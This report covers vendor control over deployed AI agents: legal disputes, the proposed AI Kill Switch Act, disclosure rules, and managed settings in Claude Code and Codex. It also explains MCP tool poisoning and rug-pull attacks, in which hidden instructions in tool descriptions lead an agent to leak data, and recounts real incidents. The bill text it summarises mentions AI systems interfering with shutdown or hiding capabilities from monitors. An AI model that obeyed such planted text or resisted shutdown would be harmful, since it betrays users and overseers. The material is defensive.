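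Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but is concerned about a company that takes the work and keeps a say in how the customer uses the product.

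The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had no quarrel with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

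For other customers, the undisputed facts matter more than the label. Claude Gov runs without most of the channels that Claude Code leaves open, so Anthropic can evidently supply a model that it cannot alter after delivery and let the customer test each replacement before accepting it. Few companies have the Pentagon's bargaining power, but a buyer with a sensitive deployment can ask for similar terms if it accepts that fixes will arrive more slowly.

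### An order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, recounts the episode. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

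For 19 days, customers could not use models they may have tested and approved, because of an order that neither they nor Anthropic controlled. Pinning a model by its full name would not have helped, because pinning works only while the vendor still serves the model. Falling back to an older model keeps the agent running but can change which safety checks are available, as Claude Code's auto mode shows. Deployers should therefore test the fallback as carefully as their first choice.

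### The kill-switch bill

Six weeks after that order, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. In their announcement, they cited the government's action of 12 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Congress had not passed the bill by 6 August, when Lieu called for it to become law in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

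The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

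The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no such harm, such as an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown or hiding a capability from those monitoring it. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds broader than the bill's text, since the text allows an order only after an incident.

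A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable and preserve the model's usage records and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

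The bill has one useful disclosure provision, which would require the company to notify each operator and user, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. The company would have no such duty when it throttled or suspended a model on its own initiative, which is likely to happen far more often. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

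The Pentagon treated Anthropic's supposed ability to shut Claude off as a threat to national security, but the bill would require companies like Anthropic to have that ability. Its text contains no exception for military systems. If it passed unchanged, a model that its maker cannot access after delivery could satisfy the Pentagon but break the law, unless the department's rules allowed it.

### What disclosure rules require

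Few laws require a vendor to tell users that it has changed a flag. The closest rules apply to particular kinds of product, and under most of them the test is whether a change takes the product outside what someone has already assessed.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a system it classes as high-risk, such as one used in hiring, education or credit scoring, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

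Suppose a vendor sells a hiring agent that ranks written applications, and later uses a flag to let it score video interviews. Turning on the flag could well be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover video. Switching video scoring on or off would not be one if the vendor had already assessed and documented both settings.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe such planned changes in the instructions they give customers, so a buyer can ask to see the description. If a customer's administrator substantially modifies a high-risk system, the customer may become its legal provider and take on a provider's obligations.

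The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Buyers should confirm which date applies to their system. A general coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

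The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to apply to an ordinary agent, because it covers most software sold in the EU. It can also cover the vendor's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. The Act requires manufacturers to protect a product's programs, commands and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised. It is unclear whether a user who clicked through the terms of service has authorised every later flag change, and the courts will probably have to decide.

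The same law requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions. Claude Code's releases often combine fixes with new defaults, so a user who wants the fixes gets the defaults too. The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users.

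American rules on medical devices offer the best model for a contract. In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

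The FDA can require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan. Its non-binding guidance also recommends telling users that a device has a plan and updating the labelling as changes are made. An agent vendor could do much the same by listing the flags it expects to change, the values each may take and the tests it has run on them.

Apple's rule is private but applies to far more software. Its App Store guidelines, which already included the rule in 2020, prohibit hidden, dormant or undocumented features and require developers to describe new functions to Apple's reviewers in specific terms. Developers can still use feature flags, as many iPhone apps do, but they must tell Apple what the flags can turn on.

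### Epic's payment button

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, broke that rule deliberately. Apple required iPhone games to sell digital goods through its own payment system, on which it generally took a 30% commission. In August 2020, Epic submitted a new version of *Fortnite* containing code for a second payment option that would send the money directly to Epic. Epic left the option off and did not mention it to Apple, which approved the app.

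On 13 August, Epic changed a setting on its servers. Players who already had the approved version now saw two ways to pay, without having to install anything. Epic's was about 20% cheaper. Apple removed *Fortnite* from the App Store the same day, and Epic filed a lawsuit it had prepared beforehand.

Removing the game from the store did not remove it from people's phones. Between August and October 2020, Epic collected $12,167,719 through the new option on Apple's devices. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who ruled in *Epic Games v. Apple* on 10 September 2021, found that Epic had broken its contract and ordered it to pay Apple's share:

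$12,167,719 × 0.30 = $3,650,315.70

The judge added 30% of any such revenue after October. An appeals court upheld the finding of breach in 2023. Epic lost most of its claims but won an order letting developers direct customers to other ways to pay.

Apple inspected the program but missed the change because the value that controlled it was on Epic's servers. The disclosure rule didn't prevent the change either, but it gave Apple grounds to act afterwards. Apple found out quickly only because Epic wanted publicity and emailed Apple about its plans, which a company trying to hide a change would not have done.

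The payment option was also easy to see because it appeared on the screen with a price. If a vendor remotely changed a sentence in an agent's prompt, the screen might not change. Some vendors publish their prompts, but a disclosure rule that depends on the vendor's honesty works best when someone else can check what the vendor discloses.

### Questions to put in the contract

The law leaves most of these changes to the vendor's discretion, so a buyer who wants notice will usually have to ask for it. Small customers may not be able to change a vendor's standard terms, but they can still send the questions and keep the written answers. If the vendor refuses to answer, the customer still learns which risks it will have to manage itself.

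- Which roles at the vendor can change our agents' settings, prompts, tools or models, and who must approve a change? Can an AI agent make one?
- Which outside companies store or calculate our settings? Will you tell us before you replace one, or when one changes owner?
- Which changes can you make without our agreement? We would accept immediate restrictions for safety, but we want to approve anything that removes a permission prompt, adds a tool or moves us to another model.
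- How much notice will you give of a planned change? After an emergency change, how soon will you tell us what you did and why?
- If we stay on one version, which of the flags, models and server-side checks also stay the same, and for how long?
- Can you give our organisation, or one of our users, a value that other customers don't have? Can we see every value that applies to us?
- Which of your usage restrictions exist only in the contract, and which can the software enforce by refusing or stopping work?
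- If a government orders you to withdraw or restrict a model, will you tell us as soon as the law allows? What happens to jobs that are already running, and which model takes over?
- Which changes have you assessed in advance? If a change means that we need a new legal or safety assessment, who pays for it?
- How long do you keep the history of changes that affected us, and will you give it to us after an incident?
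- If we leave, or you withdraw the product, how long will you keep it running while we move? The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for the removal of Claude from its own systems, so a 30-day exit clause may be too short for a company that has built much of its work around an agent.

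## Setting an organisation's own policy

A customer that gets weak answers from a vendor can still set its own rules. Claude Code and Codex both accept managed settings from an organisation's administrators. In Claude Code, these override a downloaded project's settings and most command-line options, although for some managed settings a developer's stricter value still applies.

Administrators can deliver the settings from the vendor's cloud, through mobile device management (MDM), or in a file on each machine. For cloud delivery, they enter the policy in the vendor's web console, and each copy of the agent fetches it. Cloud delivery needs no management software on the laptop, so it suits companies whose staff use their own devices. MDM suits companies that already manage their laptops. A file in a protected system folder suits Linux machines, build servers and custom disk images.

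Claude Code's cloud settings come with Team and Enterprise plans, and only an organisation's Owners can edit them. On 24 November, Anthropic described these settings as one policy for the whole organisation, but its page of 29 November says Enterprise customers can have a separate configuration for each group. Codex administrators can also assign policies by group, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

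### How MDM delivers a setting

When a device enrols in MDM, it accepts configuration from the company's management server. On a Mac, the administrator puts the agent's settings into a configuration profile, a file of settings for macOS and the programs on it. The management server notifies the Mac through Apple's push service, and the Mac connects to the server and downloads the profile. macOS stores the values as managed preferences, under the name `com.anthropic.claudecode` for Claude Code and `com.openai.codex` for Codex. Each agent reads its values from the Mac and does not contact the management server.

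On Windows, a tool such as Intune or Group Policy writes the settings into the registry, the system's configuration database. Claude Code reads them from a single text value, `Settings`, under `HKLM\SOFTWARE\Policies\ClaudeCode`, which only administrators can write to. The same value can also be in the current user's part of the registry (`HKCU`), but the user can edit it there, so Claude Code reads it only when it finds no administrator's policy. For Codex on Windows, OpenAI documents a policy file, `requirements.toml`, in a system folder.

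On a Mac, Claude Code's profile has one entry per setting, so reviewers can read it directly. Codex's profile holds the whole policy file as a single base64-encoded string, which reviewers can't read without decoding. The company should therefore keep a plain-text copy of the policy and review changes in that.

An MDM console can report that a profile is on a device, but this does not prove that the agent is following it. In Claude Code, the `/status` command names the source in use: `(remote)` for the cloud, `(plist)` or `(HKLM)` for MDM, and `(file)` for a settings file. OpenAI suggests asking users to restart Codex and check the startup configuration summary.

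### Which sessions a policy reaches

According to Anthropic, cloud settings apply to all members of an organisation, while MDM and file settings apply to all users of a computer. Many companies need both, because some sessions don't run on a company computer and others don't use a company login.

| Claude Code session | Cloud settings | MDM policy or file on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, code editor or desktop app's Code tab, with a Team or Enterprise login | Yes | Yes |
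| The same programs, using Claude through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | Only through a gateway the company runs | Yes |
| Cloud session on Anthropic's machines | Yes | No |
| Cloud session on the company's own machines | Yes | The settings file in the machine's disk image |
| Automated job with an API key from the Claude Console | Only settings of the Console organisation that owns the key | Yes |
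| Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, on the user's machine | No | Yes, unless it runs in a full virtual machine |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | No | No |

Automated jobs are easy to miss when setting policy. A company's Console organisation is separate from its Team or Enterprise organisation, so a ban that an Owner sets in the Team settings does not apply to a nightly job that uses a Console key. To cover that job, the company can put a settings file on the machine that runs it, or switch the job to a token from the Team or Enterprise organisation.

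Neither channel reaches Cowork sessions on Anthropic's machines. The only settings that still apply are an organisation's lists of permitted and blocked plugin sources, which Anthropic's website checks when someone adds a source there.

Codex's cloud policy applies in its terminal program, desktop app and editor extension when the user signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. OpenAI (2026) says it requires its own staff to log in to Codex through ChatGPT and ties that login to the company's workspace. A company that relies on the cloud to deliver its policy needs a similar rule, because the policy would not apply to staff who log in with a personal account.

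### Defaults and locks

Some managed settings are only starting values. OpenAI calls these "managed defaults", and calls limits that users can't override "requirements". Users can change a managed default during a session, but it returns at the next launch. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user.

In Claude Code, a managed `model` value is only a default, so a developer can still pick another model for a session. To restrict the choice, the administrator has to set `availableModels`. Developers can also add their own "allow" permission rules to the organisation's list unless the administrator sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`.

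That lock makes Claude Code ignore all of the developer's own permission rules, including the strict ones. For example, a developer's rule against reading a folder of client records would stop applying once the lock was on. Anthropic advises administrators to move any "deny" and "ask" rules that people rely on into the managed settings. They should collect those rules before turning on the lock.

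Codex administrators can also fix individual feature flags. Setting `computer_use = false` in the requirements disables the feature that lets Codex operate the computer's screen, and users cannot turn it back on in a settings file. If the administrator does not set a flag, the feature's availability still depends on OpenAI's rollout. In Claude Code, an administrator who opts out of feature flags by setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` on every machine also loses the usage data for the organisation's own analytics dashboard.

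### When two policies meet on one machine

Suppose a company's engineering managers control the cloud console and its IT department controls MDM. The managers use the console to forbid anyone from turning off the agent's approval requests. IT uses MDM to require the agent to work in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach. Neither group repeats the other's rule.

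If an organisation's Codex cloud policy contains `allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]` and its MDM policy contains `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`, both rules apply. Codex looks up each field separately, checking the cloud policy first, then the MDM policy, then the file on the machine, and uses the first value it finds. Here it takes the approval rule from the cloud policy and the sandbox rule from the MDM policy. If the cloud policy also contained a sandbox rule, even an empty list, Codex would use that rule and ignore the one in the MDM policy.

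Claude Code checks the same three places in the same order, but by default it stops at the first one that delivers any policy setting. The cloud policy turns off the mode that skips permission checks, so Claude Code adopts it and ignores the MDM policy, including IT's `sandbox.enabled`. Developers cannot skip the permission checks, but they have no sandbox unless they turned one on themselves. Claude Code shows no warning, though in recent versions the "Skipped sources" line in `/status` lists the ignored policy.

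The same thing can happen long after a successful rollout. A company might run for months on a thorough MDM policy until an Owner uses the cloud console to change how long Claude Code keeps old transcripts. That one value makes the cloud settings take precedence, and most of the MDM policy stops applying.

Anthropic lists exceptions, which are settings that Claude Code reads from every administrator source. They include several locks on the sandbox's network and file access, the list of blocked tool servers, the cap on model effort, and the setting that makes startup fail closed. Environment variables also combine one by one, so a `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` value in the MDM policy still applies if the cloud policy doesn't set it. `sandbox.enabled` is not on the list, so Claude Code could apply IT's lock on the sandbox's network access but never turn the sandbox on.

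For the settings that decide which organisation a user must sign in to, the order is reversed and the machine's policy overrides the cloud's. This makes sense because the cloud policy comes from whichever organisation the user has already joined.

Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to combine the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"`. They must do this in the highest-ranking source, which in the example is the cloud policy. Both rules would then apply. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, lists are joined, locks take the strictest value, and most other settings come from the highest-ranking source that contains them. The joined lists include "allow" rules, so a permissive file left over from an old test would widen the policy.

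Merging does not preserve every setting from lower-ranking sources. Claude Code reads `permissions.defaultMode`, which sets the starting permission mode, only from the highest-ranking source, even if that source omits it. If IT had used MDM to start every session in Manual mode, the managers' cloud policy would cancel that setting with or without merging, and sessions could start in auto mode.

OpenAI layers all three sources for its own staff, keeping a common baseline while it tests different configurations on particular teams. This works because Codex fills the gaps in one layer from the next. But it does not fill gaps between groups in the cloud policy, so a user who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching group's policy.

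For Claude Code, the safest arrangement is to write one complete policy and deliver the same text through both the cloud and MDM, so that it makes little difference which source takes precedence.

### When the fetch fails

MDM and file settings are already on the machine at startup, but cloud settings may not be. The table shows what can happen when an agent tries to fetch cloud settings.

| | Fetch succeeds | Fetch fails, saved copy exists | Fetch fails, no saved copy |
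|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | The new settings apply, sometimes shortly after the session opens | Starts on the saved copy and warns the user; a few values wait for a successful fetch | Starts without the cloud policy and warns the user; MDM and file settings still apply |
| Claude Code, fail-closed option | Starts once the settings arrive | Exits | Exits |
| Codex, according to its documentation | The new settings apply, and Codex saves a signed copy | Uses the copy if it has not expired | Starts without the cloud policy |

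By default, Claude Code can briefly run without the organisation's restrictions even when it fetches the settings successfully. When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they take longer, or if the developer was already signed in and the machine has no saved copy, the session opens before the restrictions take effect.

Most of the values that Claude Code applies only after a successful fetch affect the connection itself, such as the address of a proxy (a server that relays the agent's traffic), a security certificate or a login credential. If Claude Code applied an old or altered proxy address from the saved copy, it could fetch the new policy through the wrong server. MDM settings are exempt from this precaution, so a company whose laptops need a proxy to reach Anthropic should set the proxy address through MDM.

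Setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to `true` makes startup fail closed, so nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's settings service is unreachable. Login commands still work, because an expired login may be what caused the failure. Once a machine has received this value from the cloud, it saves a copy and enforces the setting at every later start. A new machine has no saved copy, so the administrator should also deliver the setting through MDM or a file.

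The option covers startup only. If a later hourly check fails, an open session carries on with the policy it already has.

Anthropic can also impose a fail-closed start, whatever the administrator chose. For Team and Enterprise logins saved on a machine, it can require the organisation's settings before any session begins. A developer whose login has expired, or who has neither the settings nor a recent saved copy of them, then can't start a session. An administrator should repeat the test for a failed fetch from time to time, because Anthropic can change the result.

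OpenAI's documentation and code for Codex conflict on what happens when the cloud policy can't be fetched. As of June 2026, OpenAI described cloud delivery as "best-effort" in its documentation, which meant that Codex would continue without the policy if it had no valid copy and the fetch failed. But in a comment in Codex's open-source code, OpenAI states that fetching fails closed for Business and Enterprise accounts. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), a history of changes to the code, dates this behaviour to 27 February and limits it at first to the terminal program. The documentation may be out of date, or it may describe the desktop app and editor extension. Until a company has tested the version it uses, it should assume that Codex can start without the cloud policy and put the essential limits in MDM or a file.

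If a policy contains a mistake, Claude Code drops the invalid entries and applies the rest, but for many restrictions it assumes the strictest value until someone fixes the mistake. If it can't read the list of forbidden actions, it doesn't apply the list of allowed ones either, so that permissions never apply without their limits. But it ignores an invalid minimum version number, because enforcing it could lock out every developer at once.

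Anthropic has changed this behaviour too. At the end of August, Claude Code skipped a settings file that was not valid JSON, the text format these files use, and went on to the next source. By late November, such a file stopped Claude Code from starting, even if the cloud had delivered a valid policy. The newer rule is safer, but a typing error in a forgotten file can now stop a whole team from working. Administrators can catch such errors by running `claude doctor` on a test machine.

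### How long a revoked permission lasts

Claude Code checks for new cloud settings once an hour while a session is open. If an Owner withdraws a permission at a random moment, a given session's next check is equally likely to fall at any point in the following 60 minutes. The average wait is 30 minutes and the longest is 60. With 600 open sessions, the expected number that have received the change after 15 minutes is

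600 × 15/60 = 150

An agent that runs a command every 20 seconds will run 90 more in an average wait and 180 in the longest.

If a laptop is offline and its session stays open, the change can arrive up to an hour after the laptop reconnects. Restarting Claude Code triggers a new fetch immediately, so in an emergency an Owner can save the change and tell everyone to restart. Some changes always need a restart, including changing the default model and removing an environment variable.

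The same delay affects the Remote Control switch in Anthropic's admin console, which lets an Owner turn off the feature for the whole organisation. Since version 2.1.286, turning it off also disconnects sessions that are already connected, but only when they next refresh the organisation's policy, about once an hour.

Policy changes sent through mobile device management (MDM) can take effect faster or slower than those sent through the vendor's cloud, depending on the agent. Claude Code checks the machine's managed preferences or registry every 30 minutes, which adds up to 30 minutes to the time MDM takes to reach the device. It reloads a settings file as soon as the file changes. Codex reads a changed MDM policy only when it next starts. OpenAI says Codex's cloud policy changes apply immediately, although a code change from February has Codex refresh its saved copy every five minutes and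 let it expire after 30.

An administrator can require a minimum version of Claude Code. This stops older versions from starting but does not end sessions already running on them, so a session left open for weeks can fall below the minimum.

### What users have had to approve

Claude Code has asked developers to approve cloud settings that could run a program on their machine, weaken the sandbox or redirect the agent's traffic. The clearest case is a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as an audit script after every file edit. Hooks run on the developer's computer, so whoever controls the organisation's cloud settings can use them to run commands on every developer's machine.

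Some environment variables need approval only for certain values. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to 1 needs no approval because it only stops data from leaving the machine. Most other values bring up the approval dialog. Setting the address that receives the organisation's own usage logs always needs approval in an interactive session.

An organisation can deliver its own CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model, and since version 2.1.260 the developer no longer has to accept it. Anthropic says it dropped this requirement because the file is text for Claude rather than a command that Claude Code runs, and because permission checks still apply to whatever Claude does as a result. Those checks offer less protection in auto mode, where another model makes most of them, so new instructions could change what the agent does without the developer approving either the text or the actions.

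The rules for commands and variables have changed as well. Anthropic states in its changelog for 31 October that settings fetched from its API now apply without an approval prompt for Team and Enterprise logins. Claude Code also refuses a saved copy that fails verification. Yet Anthropic still states on its page of 29 November that a delivered hook does not run until the developer accepts a dialog. That page is recent enough to cover skills from tool servers, a feature that arrived in late November. Version 2.1.335, which Releasebot first recorded on 3 December, stops showing the dialog when an organisation only enables a plugin. The dialog therefore still exists for some users.

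The October change probably applies to people with a Team or Enterprise login on a current version, and Anthropic probably has not yet corrected its general description. The change does not cover people who use an API key or who sign in through a company gateway, which supplies their settings, so they should still expect the dialog. It may or may not cover a token created from a Team or Enterprise account. An administrator can check by delivering a harmless hook to a test account of each kind and seeing whether the dialog appears.

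Some sessions can't show the dialog, including automated runs, the chat panel in VS Code and the desktop app's Code tab. In these sessions, settings that would need approval apply for that session only, and the dialog appears in the developer's next interactive session. A developer who uses only the VS Code chat panel may therefore never see it.

Developers lose less than it seems when the prompt is removed, because Claude Code closed if they rejected the settings. The prompt also delayed protective changes, since an audit hook could not start in an interactive session until the developer accepted it. Verification can catch a tampered copy more reliably than a developer reading a dialog can.

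The case for keeping the prompt is strongest on personal laptops. On a company laptop, the IT department can usually install whatever it likes through MDM, so a prompt from one program adds little. But Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* recommends cloud delivery for organisations without MDM and for unmanaged devices, which can include employees' own machines. Someone who signs in to a work account on their own machine lets the organisation's Owners run commands on it, and may not realise this without the prompt.

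Companies can enforce a policy immediately and still tell people about it. Claude Code's managed setting `companyAnnouncements` displays a message when a session starts, and an Owner could use it to describe each new hook or logging address. Developers can also run `/permissions` to list the rules in force and `/status` to see where the policy came from. On personal machines, the company should get the employee's written agreement before it delivers any hooks.

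### What managed settings cannot guarantee

Anthropic describes its cloud settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program on the developer's machine enforces them, and a user can get around them without administrator rights if the company doesn't manage the device. Anthropic recommends MDM for stronger enforcement, because the operating system can stop ordinary users from changing the policy. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, so some companies have their MDM tool reinstall the policy on a schedule.

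Codex administrators can set different sandbox rules for different machines based on their network names, but OpenAI similarly warns them not to treat a matching name as proof of which machine it is.

Managed settings also cover only the agent they were written for, so Claude Code's rules do not apply when a developer calls the same model from another program. Anthropic offers a separate control that a company can apply on its own network to limit which Claude organisations people can reach from it.

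These limits matter less when a cooperative developer's agent makes a mistake, which is the problem managed settings handle best. A rule against reading password files will stop most accidental reads, even if a determined user could get around it. Where a failure would be serious, the company needs a limit that does not depend on the laptop. If an agent must never change the production database, the developer's account should have no password for that database. A managed rule can then keep the agent from wasting time trying.

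## Keeping approved tools and plugins from changing

An organisation can decide which tool servers its agents may use, but a server's operator can still change the tools after the server is approved. Many agents are exposed to such changes. By July 2026, developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

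### What an approval covers

When an agent connects to a tool server, it asks for a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the tool's inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, gives the example of `get_weather`, a tool with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, the location.

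The model reads a tool's description as text, so a sentence in it can work as an instruction. If a sentence in a weather tool's description called for the user's travel dates, the agent might start sending them to the tool. The user may never see that sentence, because many agents show only a tool's name or a short summary.

The specification lets a server change its list of tools at any time. In one of its sample responses, the list has a lifetime of five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), so an agent could reuse the list for that long and then receive a different one. Someone who approved the server in the morning may by afternoon be using tools whose descriptions they have never seen.

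Approving a plugin can cover even more. Claude Code plugins can include tool servers, which start automatically when a user enables the plugin, according to Anthropic. Plugins can also include skills, which are written instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of task. Since version 2.1.331, tool servers can supply skills too. Users get plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that a company or an individual maintains. A marketplace update can add a server or rewrite a skill, even though the user approved only the earlier version.

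### Warnings and incidents

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned about "tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a developer's commentary on the warning, also describes "rug pulls", in which a server replaces a harmless tool with a malicious one after the user has approved it.

The code editor Cursor asked users to approve a tool server when it first found one in a project's settings, but afterwards it checked only the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that anyone able to edit a shared project could change the command behind an approved name. Cursor would then run the new command on colleagues' machines without asking them.

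Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space. The release notes did not mention the flaw specifically, so the researchers confirmed the fix by testing it. The fix covers the settings that start a server but not the tool descriptions, which the server sends separately.

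The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark had not made it. Its first fifteen versions worked as expected, but in September 2025 the next version also began sending a hidden copy of every email to an address unrelated to the users. The security firm Koi noticed the change and published a warning. The package's author then removed it from npm, the public library that distributed it, but copies already installed kept working.

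Users who let their agents fetch the latest version received the change automatically, but those who had pinned an earlier version did not. The extra recipient was in the program's code, so comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed it.

Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers used poisoned tool descriptions against agents at a growing range of companies in 2026. In its example, a finance team approves an outside tool that checks bank details on invoices. Someone later edits the tool's description, and the agent starts including information about unpaid invoices in its requests. The agent has permission for each step, so ordinary access controls may not flag them. Microsoft notes that such an edit takes effect without further review unless the company requires changed descriptions to be approved again.

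### How often tools change

Measured rates of change depend heavily on what researchers compare. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address, and 40.6% had made what he calls silent changes, in which the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes.

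Most of these silent changes were probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts as one. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. The owners may only have changed hosting companies, but customers' data would still go to machines they had not reviewed. The registry does not store tool definitions, so its records could not show whether the tools themselves had changed.

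In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed 19,099 servers in the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% had changed their registry description and 11.9% had changed some part of their entry. About three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, and the text a server sends to the model can change even if its registry description stays the same.

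*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compares the tools themselves between the first and latest versions of the servers it covers. Developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. That is much more change than the registry summaries suggest, though the periods differ.

A version number doesn't prove that a tool has stayed the same either. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools responded differently than they had at the start, although every server still reported its original version. The final raw count was ten tools, but the test setup itself caused three of those differences. A company that tests tools this way should expect similar false alarms.

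Estimates of hidden instructions are less certain. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026) repeats a figure of roughly 5.5% of servers. This matches a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source servers, where it would be about 104 servers. But automated scanners can overcount. When Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real problems. His sample covered other kinds of weakness, so the 56% rate can't be used to adjust the 5.5% figure, but it is a reason not to treat every flagged description as an attack.

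A change to a description is therefore far more likely to be maintenance than an attack. A company needs a way to catch the rare dangerous edit without stopping work for every reworded sentence.

### Allow servers by identity

An allowlist restricts agents to servers an administrator has approved. In Claude Code, the `allowedMcpServers` setting can identify a server by its web address, the exact command that starts it, or its name. Anthropic warns that a name is "not a security control", because a user can call any server `github`. If the list contains any addresses, every remote server must match one of them, and if it contains any commands, every local server must match one of those.

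Administrators also need to set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, because otherwise Claude Code adds users' own allowlists to the organisation's. For tighter control, they can deploy a `managed-mcp.json` file, which stops users from adding their own servers. Blocked servers may disappear without explanation, so the organisation should tell developers before it introduces either restriction.

Other agents offer similar controls:

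- GitHub Copilot has let enterprises match servers by address, command or name since August 2026. It blocks a server if it can't verify the configuration, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026).
- Codex requires both the name and the identity to match, where the identity is a command or an address. OpenAI notes that an empty list disables every server.
- Cline, another coding agent, can block remote servers that users add themselves and leave only those the organisation supplies.

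Plugins need their own list of allowed sources, which Claude Code provides through the `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting. The `blockedMarketplaces` setting excludes particular sources. Approving an outside marketplace means trusting its future contents too. A company that wants to review every update can run its own marketplace and add each plugin version only after someone has checked it. It can also set `disableDirectMcpSkills` to `true` to turn off skills from tool servers, except servers connected through Anthropic's claude.ai service.

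### Fix the version

A command can stay the same while the program it starts changes. For example, `npx -y room-finder` downloads and runs a package without specifying a version. It might run version 1.4.2 today and 1.5.0 on a new laptop next month. An allowlist that checks only the command would accept both.

Writing `npx -y room-finder@1.4.2` in both the server's configuration and the allowlist keeps the package at version 1.4.2. Claude Code compares every part of the command with the allowlist entry, so it would reject 1.5.0 until an administrator changed the entry. The package may still download newer versions of its dependencies. A company can prevent this by keeping a reviewed copy of the package and its dependencies.

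Locking versions also delays security fixes, so someone has to watch for new releases and test them. With a remote server, the customer usually can't lock the version, because the operator decides which one runs.

### Store a hash and compare it

The customer can still check what a remote server sends by hashing each tool definition, because changing even one letter produces a different hash. When the customer approves a tool, it stores the hash along with the full definition, the server's identity, the date and the approver's name. Each time the agent receives a tool list, a program recalculates the hashes and withholds any tool whose hash doesn't match an approved one.

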